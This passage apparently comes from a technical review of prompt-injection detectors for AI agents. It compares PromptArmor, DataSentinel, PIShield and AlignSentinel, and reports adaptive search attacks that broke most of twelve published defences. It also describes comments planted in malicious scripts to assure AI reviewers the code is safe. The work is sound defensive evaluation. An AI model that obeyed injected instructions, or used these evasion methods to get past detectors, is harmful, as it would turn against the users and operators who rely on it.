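In one of these rows, GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the detector. More than half of the attacks succeeded against the agent, but the detector missed about one in 800. Evidently, a model can identify an instruction as hostile when asked about it and still follow the same instruction during a task.

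The four attacks were easy to recognise because each opened with a conspicuous phrase that claimed authority or urgency. AgentDojo has also been public since 2024, so a newer model might have seen it in training. Shi and colleagues tested for this by giving GPT-4.1 the beginning of each AgentDojo text and comparing its continuation with the real one. Only 3.5% of the continuations were close enough to count as memorised. This rules out much word-for-word memorisation, but not general familiarity with these styles of attack. They also report that PromptArmor remained effective against one automated attacker that adapted to it.

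The wording of the question can greatly affect detection. GPT-3.5, an older model that did much worse than the others, did not recognise the term "prompt injection". Adding a definition cut its miss rate from 60% to 16% but raised its false-alarm rate from 0.06% to 11%. The newer models did equally well with either wording.

PromptArmor can use any model behind an ordinary paid interface as its detector, and the operator doesn't have to change the assistant. It costs more to run, because every tool result requires another call to a large model, which has to write out an answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RedVisor* that operators who run their own models need roughly twice the memory to add a second model of the same size, and that their system has to process each document twice, once in each model.

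RedVisor adds a small component of about 70 million parameters to the top layer of the assistant's own model. With the component switched on, the model analyses the document in writing and points out any injection. The software then switches the component off, and the model answers the user with that analysis in its context, reusing its earlier computation on the document. This was more than twice as fast as running the same two steps on separate processors. RedVisor requires control over the model and the software that runs it, so a company that accesses its model through an API cannot use it.

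A small detector model would also save money, but *RedVisor* suggests that PromptArmor does not work well with one. With detector models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, five fixed attacks on an assistant built on Llama-3-8B succeeded 42% to 68% of the time, compared with 58% to 73% without a defence.

PromptArmor assumes that the detector model can judge a hostile text without obeying it. This can fail, as in Marco Buono's 2022 example, where a line addressed to the detector was enough to get an injection approved. PromptArmor also assumes that the detector can recognise an injection, either from its wording or because it does not match what the user asked for.

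### The known-answer test

The known-answer test checks whether an email changes how a model behaves, rather than asking the model for its opinion. The software generates a random key, such as seven letters, and tells a separate model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, which is the suspect email. If the email is harmless, the model repeats the key. If the email contains an injection, the model may follow the injected instruction instead and omit the key, so the software flags the email whenever the key is missing. The separate model has no tools, so an attacker who hijacks it can't use it to take actions.

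Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trace the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. They found that an ordinary model is not very good at this task. It failed to repeat the key for up to 10% of harmless texts, depending on the task, and repeated the key despite an injection in up to 21% of cases with computer-optimised attacks. They therefore fine-tuned the detector model to be easier to hijack, so that an injection would be more likely to stop it from repeating the key.

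They describe the training as a minimax game, in which one side picks the worst case for the other and the other side then minimises the damage. Let *g* be the detector model and *f* the assistant's model. The instruction to repeat the key *k* is *s*, and the user's instruction is *t*. A harmless text is *x*, the same text with an injection is *x′*, and *y* is the output the attacker wants from the assistant. The loss ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* + *x*)) measures how far the detector model is from producing the key when it receives *s* followed by *x*. It is close to zero if the model is almost certain to produce the key, and large if the key is unlikely. The training objective is

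min over *g* of { average of max over *x′* of [ −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* + *x′*)) − α · ℓ(*y*, *f*(*t* + *x′*)) ] + β · average of ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* + *x*)) }

The attacker tries to make both losses in the square brackets small. The first is small when the detector model still repeats the key, so the attack goes unnoticed, and the second is small when the assistant does what the attacker wants. Without the second loss, the attacker could win by submitting a harmless text. The defender then adjusts *g* in the opposite direction, to make the key unlikely after an injected text. The last term keeps the key likely after a harmless text, which prevents false alarms. The weights α and β balance these aims, and Liu and colleagues set both to 1.

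Nobody can solve this problem exactly, so the researchers approximate a solution over three rounds of training. In each round, a search program simulating the attacker looks for injected texts that beat the current detector model, and the researchers then update the model on those texts and on harmless ones. The search program has access to the key, which a real attacker would not have.

Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven standard language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. Each served both as the user's task and as the task the attacker wanted done instead. It flagged 1% of harmless texts on one task and none on the other six. Across nine published attacks, it missed no hand-written injections and at most 7% of computer-optimised ones.

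These figures come from tests on short texts, with attacks the researchers chose. In PromptArmor, Shi and colleagues tested DataSentinel on AgentDojo and found that it still raised almost no false alarms (0.10%) but missed 48.8% of the injections. Three of DataSentinel's five authors also worked on PromptArmor, so the misses are unlikely to be the result of outsiders testing it unfairly. DataSentinel was trained on 500 short news items, which look nothing like a bank's transaction list or a calendar entry. Text classifiers fail similarly on unfamiliar kinds of document.

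The known-answer test assumes that text that hijacks the assistant will also distract the detector model, but an injection's effect depends on the instruction it competes with. Liu and colleagues showed this with two models that other researchers had trained to resist injection, using each as both detector and assistant. When attacks were optimised to evade the test, the two models still repeated the key, and so missed the injection, in 99% and 95% of cases. About one in twenty of the missed injections still made the same model do the attacker's task when it was working on the user's request. Training that makes a model a safer assistant can therefore make it nearly useless as this kind of detector.

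The test also relies on the attack containing an instruction. If the assistant's task is to judge whether reviews are positive, an attacker can write a misleading review that contains no instruction for the detector model to follow. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel is much less effective when the attacker's task is of the same type as the user's.

Each DataSentinel check took about 1.6 seconds on one graphics processor, while the assistant's model took about 15 seconds to do its task. A detector model with one billion parameters cut the check to 0.7 seconds and still missed only about 1% of attacks. Fine-tuning took three hours and would cost about 90 cents on a rented processor. The operator needs full access to the detector model but not to the assistant's. Liu and colleagues used Llama-3-8B as the assistant during training. When they optimised attacks against four other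 models, DataSentinel missed at most 1% of them.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Later layers use these activations to predict the next token. The last token's activations can contain information from all the earlier tokens, so they serve as a rough summary of the whole text. An activation probe takes such a list as input and computes a score before the model writes anything.

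Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, used about the simplest probe possible. If *h* is the list of activations for the last token at one chosen layer, then

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. PIShield flags the text if the score is above 0.5. To find the weights, the researchers ran 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 texts with an inserted instruction through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that they left unchanged. They trained a separate probe on every layer and kept the one that was most accurate on a fifth of the examples, which they had set aside. The final layer was not the best, perhaps because its activations are too specialised for predicting the next word.

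The probe seems to pick up a by-product of training models to follow instructions. When Zou and colleagues tried it on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not had this training, no layer gave good results.

They also ran several other detectors on the same texts. The table shows averages over six harmless datasets and eight datasets with injections.

| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Injections missed | Seconds per text |
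|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.033 |
| PromptArmor | 1.3% | 45.9% | 1.04 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 10.4% | 0.75 |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 40.3% | 8.7% | 0.012 |
| ProtectAI's text classifier | 10.1% | 75.9% | 0.012 |
| PIGuard | 0.7% | 70.2% | 0.013 |

PIShield is Zou and colleagues' own detector, and they built most of the attacked datasets themselves. Even so, the other rows show that a detector's published error rates may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. PromptArmor missed 0.13% of injections in its own paper, using GPT-4.1, but nearly half here, including 93% on a dataset made from exam questions. Some of these attacks asked only for a particular wrong answer to the user's question, which looks less suspicious than an order to send money. DataSentinel's false alarms came almost entirely from two datasets of long documents, where it flagged nearly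 every text. One possible reason is that, after thousands of words, its detector model no longer followed the request for the key.

PIShield is about 30 times faster than PromptArmor because the model processes the text once and doesn't generate any. The operator needs access to the model's activations, which most commercial models don't provide. If the assistant uses a closed model, the operator can run the probe on a smaller open model that processes the email first, but running a second model takes extra compute.

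Fomin's tests showed that a probe can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Zou and colleagues partly avoid this problem, because most of their test texts come from different sources than the training texts. But PIShield also assumes that an instruction inside a document is a sign of attack. The clean texts in its training were encyclopedia passages and material that accompanies exercises, and the harmless test sets were mostly passages for answering questions. Few such texts contain instructions, so a false-positive rate of 0.5% on them is weak evidence of how often PIShield would flag ordinary emails. Zou and colleagues warn that it may flag harmless instructions.

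### Harmless documents that contain instructions

A detector that treats every instruction as an attack would flag many harmless texts. Real marketing emails tell the reader to click a link or enter a code at the checkout, and recipes, manuals, meeting invitations and messages from a manager also contain instructions. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker. The checker returns advice, such as using the active voice, that the assistant is supposed to follow.

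Jia and colleagues sort tool results into three classes: those containing an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, those containing an instruction that fits it, and those containing no instruction. The same sentence can belong to different classes depending on the request, so the detector has to consider both the request and the tool result.

AlignSentinel does this through the model's attention weights. A model has many layers, each with several attention heads that compute their own weights between tokens. For every pair of one token from the tool result and one from the user's request, AlignSentinel collects the weights from all heads in all layers into a list. One version averages these lists over all pairs and passes the result to a small neural network, which gives a probability for each class. The other version runs each list through another small network before averaging,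 which preserves more detail and was usually more accurate. In the researchers' examples, the attention weights from the tool result to the user's request were lower when the tool result contained a conflicting instruction than when it was harmless.

No existing benchmark had enough examples of all three classes, so Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new one. It covers eight areas, such as coding and shopping, with ten simulated agents in each. They trained a detector for each area on eight of its agents and tested it on the other two. With each of three open models, the more accurate version averaged at most 1% false alarms and 3% misses across the eight areas for injections in tool results. Most of the remaining errors were mix-ups between text with fitting instructions and text with none, which are harmless because the assistant may read both. On the same data, Prompt Guard 2 raised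 no false alarms but missed 70% to 100% of the injections, depending on the area. DataSentinel flagged nearly half of the harmless tool results in two areas.

It is less clear that the good results come from the attention weights. The researchers also trained an ordinary DeBERTa-based text classifier on the same examples. It received only the tool result, without the user's request, so it should not have been able to tell whether an instruction fitted the request. Yet it missed no injections in five of the eight areas and flagged at most 3% of harmless tool results in any of them. In much of this benchmark, then, the conflicting instructions must differ from the fitting ones in ways that are visible without the request. One published example proposes a resale scam to a shopping assistant, which would look suspicious whatever the user had asked for.

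The request mattered more for direct injection, where the user tries to break a rule in the system prompt. There the text classifier missed up to 72% of the conflicting instructions, while AlignSentinel missed almost none. Using three classes instead of two added little. When Jia and colleagues trained AlignSentinel only to separate conflicting texts from all others, its error rates on tool results rose but didn't exceed 4% in any area.

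Without further training, AlignSentinel also did well on two benchmarks by other researchers. On one, the more accurate version made almost no errors on tool results but missed 4% to 10% of users' attempts to break a rule. On the other, it flagged up to 6% of harmless texts and missed up to 5% of injections, depending on the model.

Like PIShield, AlignSentinel needs access to a model's internals and does not have to wait for a written answer. But it has to process far more numbers than PIShield. A tool result of 1,000 tokens and a request of 50 tokens make 50,000 token pairs, each with one attention weight for every head in every layer, and software built for speed normally does not store these weights.

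AlignSentinel also assumes that the user's request is specific enough to conflict with the attack. If a user asks an assistant to check an inbox for anything urgent, the request does not specify what to do with the other messages, so an injected instruction to mark one as read could pass for ordinary tidying. Dziemian and colleagues designed their inbox attack to stay this close to the agent's normal work.

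## What happens when attackers adapt to the detector

An attacker who knows that a detector screens the inbox has to achieve two things with one text. The marketing email must score below the detector's threshold, and it must still make the assistant leave the deadline out of the summary. If *x* is the text, *D*(*x*) the detector's score and *t* the threshold, the attack works only if

*D*(*x*) < *t*, and the assistant follows the instruction in *x*.

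An attacker needs only one such text, and there are countless ways to phrase the same instruction. A test with fixed attacks tries a few hundred or a few thousand of them, all written without regard to the detector. Even if the detector catches 99% of these, the test can't show whether some other text would meet both conditions, or how long an attacker would need to find it.

### What attackers can see and how often they can try

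In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access has the model's weights and can observe everything that happens inside it. An attacker with less access can submit any text and see the resulting scores. An attacker with the least access sees only the final output, such as a verdict of "injection" or "harmless".

These levels of access differ in how much an attacker learns from a failed attempt. Suppose rewording an email lowers its score from 0.97 to 0.80, but the detector still flags it because the threshold is 0.5. An attacker who sees only verdicts can't tell that the rewording helped, while one who sees scores knows to continue in that direction. An attacker with full access can also calculate which changes to the text are likely to lower the score.

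An attacker may have more access to the detector than to the assistant. The weights of Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and ProtectAI's classifier are public, so anyone who guesses which one a company uses can practise on a private copy without the company seeing the attempts. The assistant's model is often closed, though an attacker may be able to open an account with the same service and practise there. Someone who only emails a stranger may have less than the lowest level of access, because they may never find out what the detector or the assistant did with the message.

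An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 attempts and above 99.9% after 800. Attackers who learn from their failures should do better. When a single success is enough to cause harm, such as leaking a file, a detector that stops 99% of attempts offers little protection unless the operator also limits how often an attacker can try.

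### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much computing power it would take. They chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence. Their main tool was a search program. A language model proposed attack texts, the program tried them on the defended agent, and the results guided the next proposals, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. When the defence was a text classifier, the program also received the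 classifier's score and verdict. For some defences they instead used reinforcement learning, which also updates the attacking model based on the results of its attempts. They used a gradient-based attack, which needs access to the model's internals, against only one defence. They also held a public contest for human attackers.

Most of the prompt-injection tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's workplace, travel and chat tools, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, because a search program sometimes exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of breaking the defence. They left out defences in which the agent sets its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on such an agent are bound to fail in most of these scenarios, but the design suits only a limited range of tasks.

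Six of the 12 defences were not detectors:

- Spotlighting marks untrusted text for the model, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these two, and the search program at least 95% of the time when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- RPO adds an optimised defensive prompt against jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time and the gradient-based attack 96%.
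- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself. The attacks succeeded in every case against the first two and 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, which had reported 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

### How each detector did

The table gives the results for the five detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. MELON runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any of its tool calls. The success rates in the search columns are the shares of scenarios in which the program found at least one working text within 800 attempts, and the median covers only those scenarios. All columns except the last are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

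| Detector | Fixed attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Median attempts needed | User tasks completed | Search succeeded, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

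PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, but the search program still beat them in most scenarios. Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack, a single well-known template. The ProtectAI row covers fewer scenarios than the others because that detector sometimes mistook the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it. This made the attacker's goal impossible, so the researchers excluded those goals. The exclusion may be why the search appears to do better against GPT-5 Mini with ProtectAI's detector than with no detector.

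PIGuard resisted the attacks best. Nasr and colleagues do not explain why, but they doubt it would keep its advantage at an acceptable false-positive rate. The Gemini agent completed only 39% of its tasks with PIGuard, down from 74%. A tendency to flag everything can't fully explain PIGuard's result, because ProtectAI's classifier reduced task completion just as much and still failed in 90% of scenarios. But the doubt seems justified, because in Liu's tests PIGuard missed nearly all of AgentDojo's injections when its threshold was set to keep false alarms rare.

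The success rate also depended on the agent's own model. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search program succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no detector and in 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that running several searches in parallel per scenario would bring the rate against GPT-5 Mini close to the others, but they did not test this.

Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user's request. A classifier given only the text can hardly flag it without also flagging a lot of ordinary mail. This is a harder problem than a gap in the training data, because the two kinds of text may look alike unless the classifier also has the user's request.

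### Detectors that rely on a secret

DataSentinel, which checks whether a suspect text stops a second model from repeating a secret key, was tested separately. The assistant had to either judge the sentiment of a text or decide whether it was spam, and the attacker had to make it do the other task without triggering the check. The reinforcement-learning attack got past DataSentinel in every case. The hijacked assistant did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence.

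Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, the only training method that made models meaningfully robust was training them on attacks optimised against them as they learned. They add that this helped only against the kinds of attack used in training. DataSentinel was trained in roughly this way, against a simulated attacker, and a different kind of attack defeated it.

Early in the training of the attacking model, DataSentinel caught nearly everything and the attack's scores stayed uniformly low. Midway through, the model found a handful of texts that partly worked and quickly refined them. If training had stopped before then, DataSentinel would have looked robust.

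MELON keeps secret the neutral request it uses for the second run. When the agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B, the search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, and in 95% with a full description of how MELON works. Secrecy helped a little, but most of the attacks did not depend on knowing the design. MELON had looked far stronger against fixed attacks. In the PromptArmor tests, Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 3.18% with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

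### Human attackers

More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges. The organisers hid the models' names and did not say whether a defence was present, but contestants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues report that the contestants beat every challenge. They produced hundreds of successful attacks against the text classifiers and Model Armor, and 69 against MELON.

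People and the search program can be compared on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the program had only one run. Three people each attempted all 29 on their own. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

Most individual submissions failed. With Prompt Guard 2 in place, between 1.0% and 23.8% succeeded, depending on the agent's model. For five of the six models, the rate was higher with the detector than without it. The contest's scoring is a more likely reason for this than the detector helping attackers. It rewarded the shortest working text, so people who had already found one kept submitting variations, and they may have done this more in some challenges than in others. Rates like these are therefore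 a poor measure of how much a detector helps. MELON had a larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. There, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, which at least suggests that it made attackers work harder.

### Adding more detectors

A second detector adds much only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. It may do so when the attacks are fixed, but not reliably when an attacker searches for text that both detectors miss. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got through when they combined several detectors. They give no success rates for the combinations, so it is unclear how many more attempts an attacker needs when a second detector is added.

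They still recommend detectors as one limited part of a defence, since they are easy to add and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *RAISED*, a paper about training models to resist injection. They ran Prompt Guard 2 with an agent built on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the detector cut the attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1% and did not reduce the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack. During attacks, however, the agent completed only 42.9% of the users' tasks, compared with 64.0% without the detector, because the software deleted every flagged tool result in full, including the parts the user needed.

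### Does evading the detector spoil the attack?

Developers of some newer detectors argue that an attacker can't easily evade the detector and hijack the assistant with the same text. To hijack the assistant, the text has to work as an instruction, and the more clearly it does so, the easier it should be to detect. If the attacker disguises it enough to evade the detector, the assistant may no longer follow it. This argument is plausible, and it would help defenders greatly if it were true in general.

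In PIShield, Zou and colleagues tested this on their own activation probe. Their simulated attacker had full access to both the probe and the assistant's model, and tried to minimise

ℓ_detector + λ · ℓ_assistant

where ℓ_detector is small when the probe considers the text clean, ℓ_assistant is small when the assistant gives the answer the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between them. The researchers ran the search on 100 examples from each of four datasets. The probe missed 2% of the resulting attacks on one dataset and none on the other three. They conclude that the attacker's two aims "may be inherently contradictory".

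However, the search ran for only 100 steps. The method it is based on originally ran for 500, according to Nasr and colleagues, who consider even the full version unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly with wording. Zou and colleagues also used only one value of λ, and did not report how often the attacks still worked on the assistant, only how often the probe missed them. It would have helped a lot to also run the search without the second term. If the search could fool the probe when it no longer had to hijack anything, that would support the idea of a contradiction, and if it still failed, the search was probably too weak. Without this comparison, the result fits either explanation.

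RedVisor has the assistant's own model write an analysis of the document before answering. Its developers, Liu and colleagues, optimised texts to make this analysis report no injection. On Llama-3-8B, RedVisor's score for locating the injected passage fell from 0.94 to 0.82 (1 is a perfect match), but the attack success rate rose only from 3% to 5%. Results were similar on the two other models they tested, with attack success rates of 4% and 7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the changes needed to evade detection often garble the injected instruction so badly that the model doesn't follow it.

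But this attack was optimised only to evade detection. The search didn't reward texts for still hijacking the assistant, so it is no surprise that the texts it produced were bad at that. A separate attack targeted the assistant and ignored the detector, and RedVisor stopped it completely on the same data. An attacker needs a text that both evades the detector and hijacks the assistant, and neither search looked for one. The evasion attacks may also have mostly failed because RedVisor still caught them, since a score of 0.82 means it still located most of the injected text.

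PromptArmor asks an off-the-shelf model to find and remove injections. Shi and colleagues tested it with a fuzzing program, which generates many variations of an attack and keeps those that succeed most often. They ran the program once against undefended agents and once against agents protected by PromptArmor, and kept the five best attack templates from each run. They excluded attacks that need access to a model's internals, reasoning that most agents run on closed models.

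| Attacks developed against | Success, no defence | Success with PromptArmor | Missed by PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agents | 70.48% | 0.00% | 4.86% |
| Agents with PromptArmor | 36.99% | 0.34% | 2.26% |

PromptArmor missed fewer of the second run's attacks than of the first's, though it should have missed more if the second run had adapted well. The second run's attacks were also much weaker against agents with no defence. The search seems to have had too little feedback to improve, because the fuzzing program is guided by which attacks succeed, and almost none succeeded against PromptArmor. Nasr and colleagues had the same difficulty when designing their own search program. They write that the search becomes essentially random when the only feedback is success or failure, so they also gave their program the agent's responses and a second model's rating of each attempt.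 Their program could also tailor a text to each scenario, whereas Shi and colleagues tested five general templates.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test PIShield, RedVisor or PromptArmor, so their results don't show that any of the three is easy to beat. They do show that evading a detector and hijacking the agent don't always conflict. Every success they counted on AgentDojo was a text that got past the detector and made the agent carry out the attacker's task, and the attack on DataSentinel had to meet both conditions too. Their data fit a weaker claim better, that a detector makes the attacker's work harder, but not very hard with the detectors tested so far. With the Gemini agent, the median number of attempts rose from 13 without a detector to between 20 and 46 with one, and the success rate fell from 100% to between 71% and 94%. Researchers have also defeated activation probes in small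 open models with optimised inputs, and retraining the probes restored much of the detection.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, but an attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and readers can't tell which from the success rate alone. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that experiments can never prove a defence robust. How much evidence a failed attack provides depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

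To learn from a failed attack, readers need to know how many attempts the attacker had, what feedback they got after each one, and whether the same search can break a system known to be weak. The search also has to aim at both of the attacker's conditions at once. Nasr and colleagues advise developers to attack their own defence by hand, since they know it best, and to release it in a form that others can easily attack. They also want companies to give human testers full details of the defence.

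Another honest approach is to claim less, as Dhouib and colleagues do. Their stated threat model covers only fixed attacks, written without reference to the model under test, by an attacker who sees neither its scores nor its internals. Under those conditions, their training method cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% with the Gemma agent. That is a good result against people who reuse known attacks. How well the method resists an attacker who searches for prompts that work has not been established. MetaSecAlign's attack success rate on the same benchmark rose from 2% to 96% under such a search, so the 1.0% may not hold either.

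## Whether a more capable detector is harder to fool

An operator can choose a detector's capability separately from that of the assistant it protects. The detector can be a tiny text classifier that screens a frontier model's inbox, or a frontier model that screens the inbox of a cheap assistant.

There is good reason to expect a more capable detector to catch more injections. If the instruction in the marketing email is written in Finnish, or worded as a polite note about tidying the inbox, a detector that reads Finnish and can compare the note with the user's request is more likely to notice it. Shi and colleagues rely on this reasoning in PromptArmor, which prompts an off-the-shelf model to find injections. They expect it to improve automatically as general-purpose models improve.

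However, greater capability could also make an LLM detector easier to fool, because a model that follows instructions better may be more likely to obey an instruction in the email to report nothing. This doesn't apply to text classifiers, which don't follow instructions, though an attacker can still search for wording that a classifier scores as harmless.

### When the assistant understands more than the detector

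If the assistant can read an encoding or a language that the detector can't, an injection written that way passes the detector as noise or harmless text and then works as an instruction to the assistant. Upgrading the assistant without upgrading the detector can therefore make the system easier to attack. The operator could block everything the detector can't read, but that would also block a lot of ordinary mail.

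A detector may also be able to read less text at once than the assistant it protects. Prompt Guard 2's window is 512 tokens, far smaller than the assistant's. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that Zhou and colleagues designed attacks around this mismatch, and every one got past the 86M version. A larger classifier with the same window would probably have the same weakness.

A more capable detector sometimes catches more attacks but takes too long to run on every input. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, ran 14 open detectors on disguised jailbreaks. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 caught all of the jailbreaks but took about 70 times as long as a fast classifier. These were jailbreaks, not injections planted by a third party, but an operator who wants to screen every email quickly faces the same trade-off.

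*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a limit on filters that run much faster than the model they protect, assuming certain cryptographic puzzles are as hard as researchers believe. For a model that takes time *t* to produce each token, there is a modified version, and a way of writing hostile prompts for it, such that no filter running in time much less than *t*^ε can reliably tell those prompts from innocent ones, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector about as slow as the model it protects. It also concerns a model constructed for the proof, so it doesn't show that any particular assistant on the market has this weakness.

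Closing the gap is expensive. When Chen and colleagues tested detectors on web pages, screening 1,000 pages cost between $19 and $181 with the frontier models and about $0.18 with their own small classifier. An operator willing to pay could use the assistant's own model as the detector, so that it could read whatever the assistant can, but a text that misleads one may well mislead the other.

Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, seems to offer direct evidence of a capability gap between models and their defences. He wrote 250 attack prompts, 25 in each of ten categories, and reports that 76% of the obfuscated ones succeeded against the strictest of three defences. He reports the same rate for the strongest class of models, and concludes that models can decode disguised text that their defences can't.

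Wang's test did not use a model, though. The defences were sets of rules that imitate a keyword filter and two more elaborate detectors, and he counted an attack as successful if the rules let it through, regardless of whether an assistant would have understood or obeyed the prompt. He acknowledges that the victim was a simulation, but the paper still describes results for models of different strengths. The rates it quotes for the strongest class of model in three categories (76%, 24% and 12%) match the strictest filter's.

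The strictest filter let through 19 obfuscated prompts (76%), compared with 18 (72%) for the next-strictest, even though it is supposed to include all of that filter's checks.

Wang's most striking figure, a 97.6% success rate for obfuscation combined with an emotional appeal, comes from a formula:

combined rate = *P*_A + *P*_B − *P*_A · *P*_B + ε

Here *P*_A and *P*_B are the rates for the two kinds of attack alone, and ε is a bonus between 0.04 and 0.14 for how well Wang thinks they complement each other. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the theorem.) With 0.76 for obfuscation and 0.44 for emotional appeals, the formula gives 0.866 before the bonus, so about 11 percentage points of the result come from an assumption. Flattery alone passed more often than emotional appeals, at 48%, but its combination with obfuscation has a lower rate, 95.8%, only because its bonus is smaller. *AttackEval*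 shows that simple rules miss disguised text, but it can't show whether a stronger LLM detector would miss it too.

### Steering an LLM detector's verdict

Most evidence that a text can influence the model judging it comes from LLM judges, language models that grade other texts, such as exam answers. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes computer-optimised injections that fooled four open models between 89% and 99% of the time on average, while the best hand-written attack reached about 40%. Models that detect malicious content have the same weakness. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in a web page can mislead language models that check the page for phishing, including on real phishing sites.

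The evidence is less clear on whether more capable judges resist attacks better. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was the most vulnerable judge under three of four attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, did better, but attacks on them still succeeded between 25.3% and 45.7% of the time.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that large models can be fooled by answers with no content. GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of answers that consisted only of a punctuation mark, and two open models with about 70 billion parameters accepted a stock opening phrase with no answer after it 60% to 90% of the time. The survey attributes this to judges solving the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer they were given, and describes this tendency as stronger in larger models. The problem is probably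 specific to grading, because a detector reading an email has no question to solve.

The largest comparison of frontier and cheaper models is Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026). Cloudflare runs small programs called Workers for its customers and uses language models to check them for abuse. In March 2026 its researchers found a script with thousands of lines of comments (text that computers ignore when running the code) written to assure any AI reader that the script was safe. They then planted similar comments in 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and had seven models judge them, making 18,400 calls in total. The study tested malware triage, not prompt-injection detection, and Cloudflare sells security products. The paper identifies the models only as "frontier" and "non-frontier".

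As few as 20 reassuring comments cut the share of scripts that one of the cheaper models flagged from 90% to 67%. Small numbers of comments hardly affected one of the frontier models, and 1,000 comments raised its rate from 67% to 76%, presumably because so many reassurances looked suspicious. But the two groups didn't differ consistently, since another of the cheaper models also flagged more scripts with 1,000 comments, reaching 91%.

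The frontier model was harder to fool but did not catch more malicious scripts. Without planted comments, it flagged 67% of them, the same share the cheaper model flagged when planted comments fooled it. These results don't establish which model is the better detector. Every script in the study was malicious, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and the study did not measure how often either model would flag harmless scripts.

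Cloudflare also reports that the models' average detection rate fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file. Some of that fall probably comes from file size, because a fixed number of comments makes up a smaller share of a larger file. With or without comments, the models caught nearly all the malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes. At 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models sometimes failed to answer in the required format, which could let a script through if the software treats a missing verdict as approval.

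Another experiment found no such effect. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), Thornton planted comments claiming that code had already passed an audit, and the comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. Such comments make a false claim and need not contain an instruction, so resisting them is a somewhat different skill from ignoring instructions.

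### Changing only the detector's model

PromptArmor's operator can vary the detector's capability by swapping in another model and leaving everything else unchanged. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 6.84% with GPT-3.5 as the detector and under 0.5% with GPT-4o and the newer models. GPT-3.5 is older as well as weaker, so this comparison doesn't isolate capability.

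Their test of three Qwen3 models is better controlled, because the models belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Each can answer directly or reason in writing first.

- The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 62.57% of harmless tool results when it answered directly. With reasoning it went to the other extreme and missed 75.71% of the injections.
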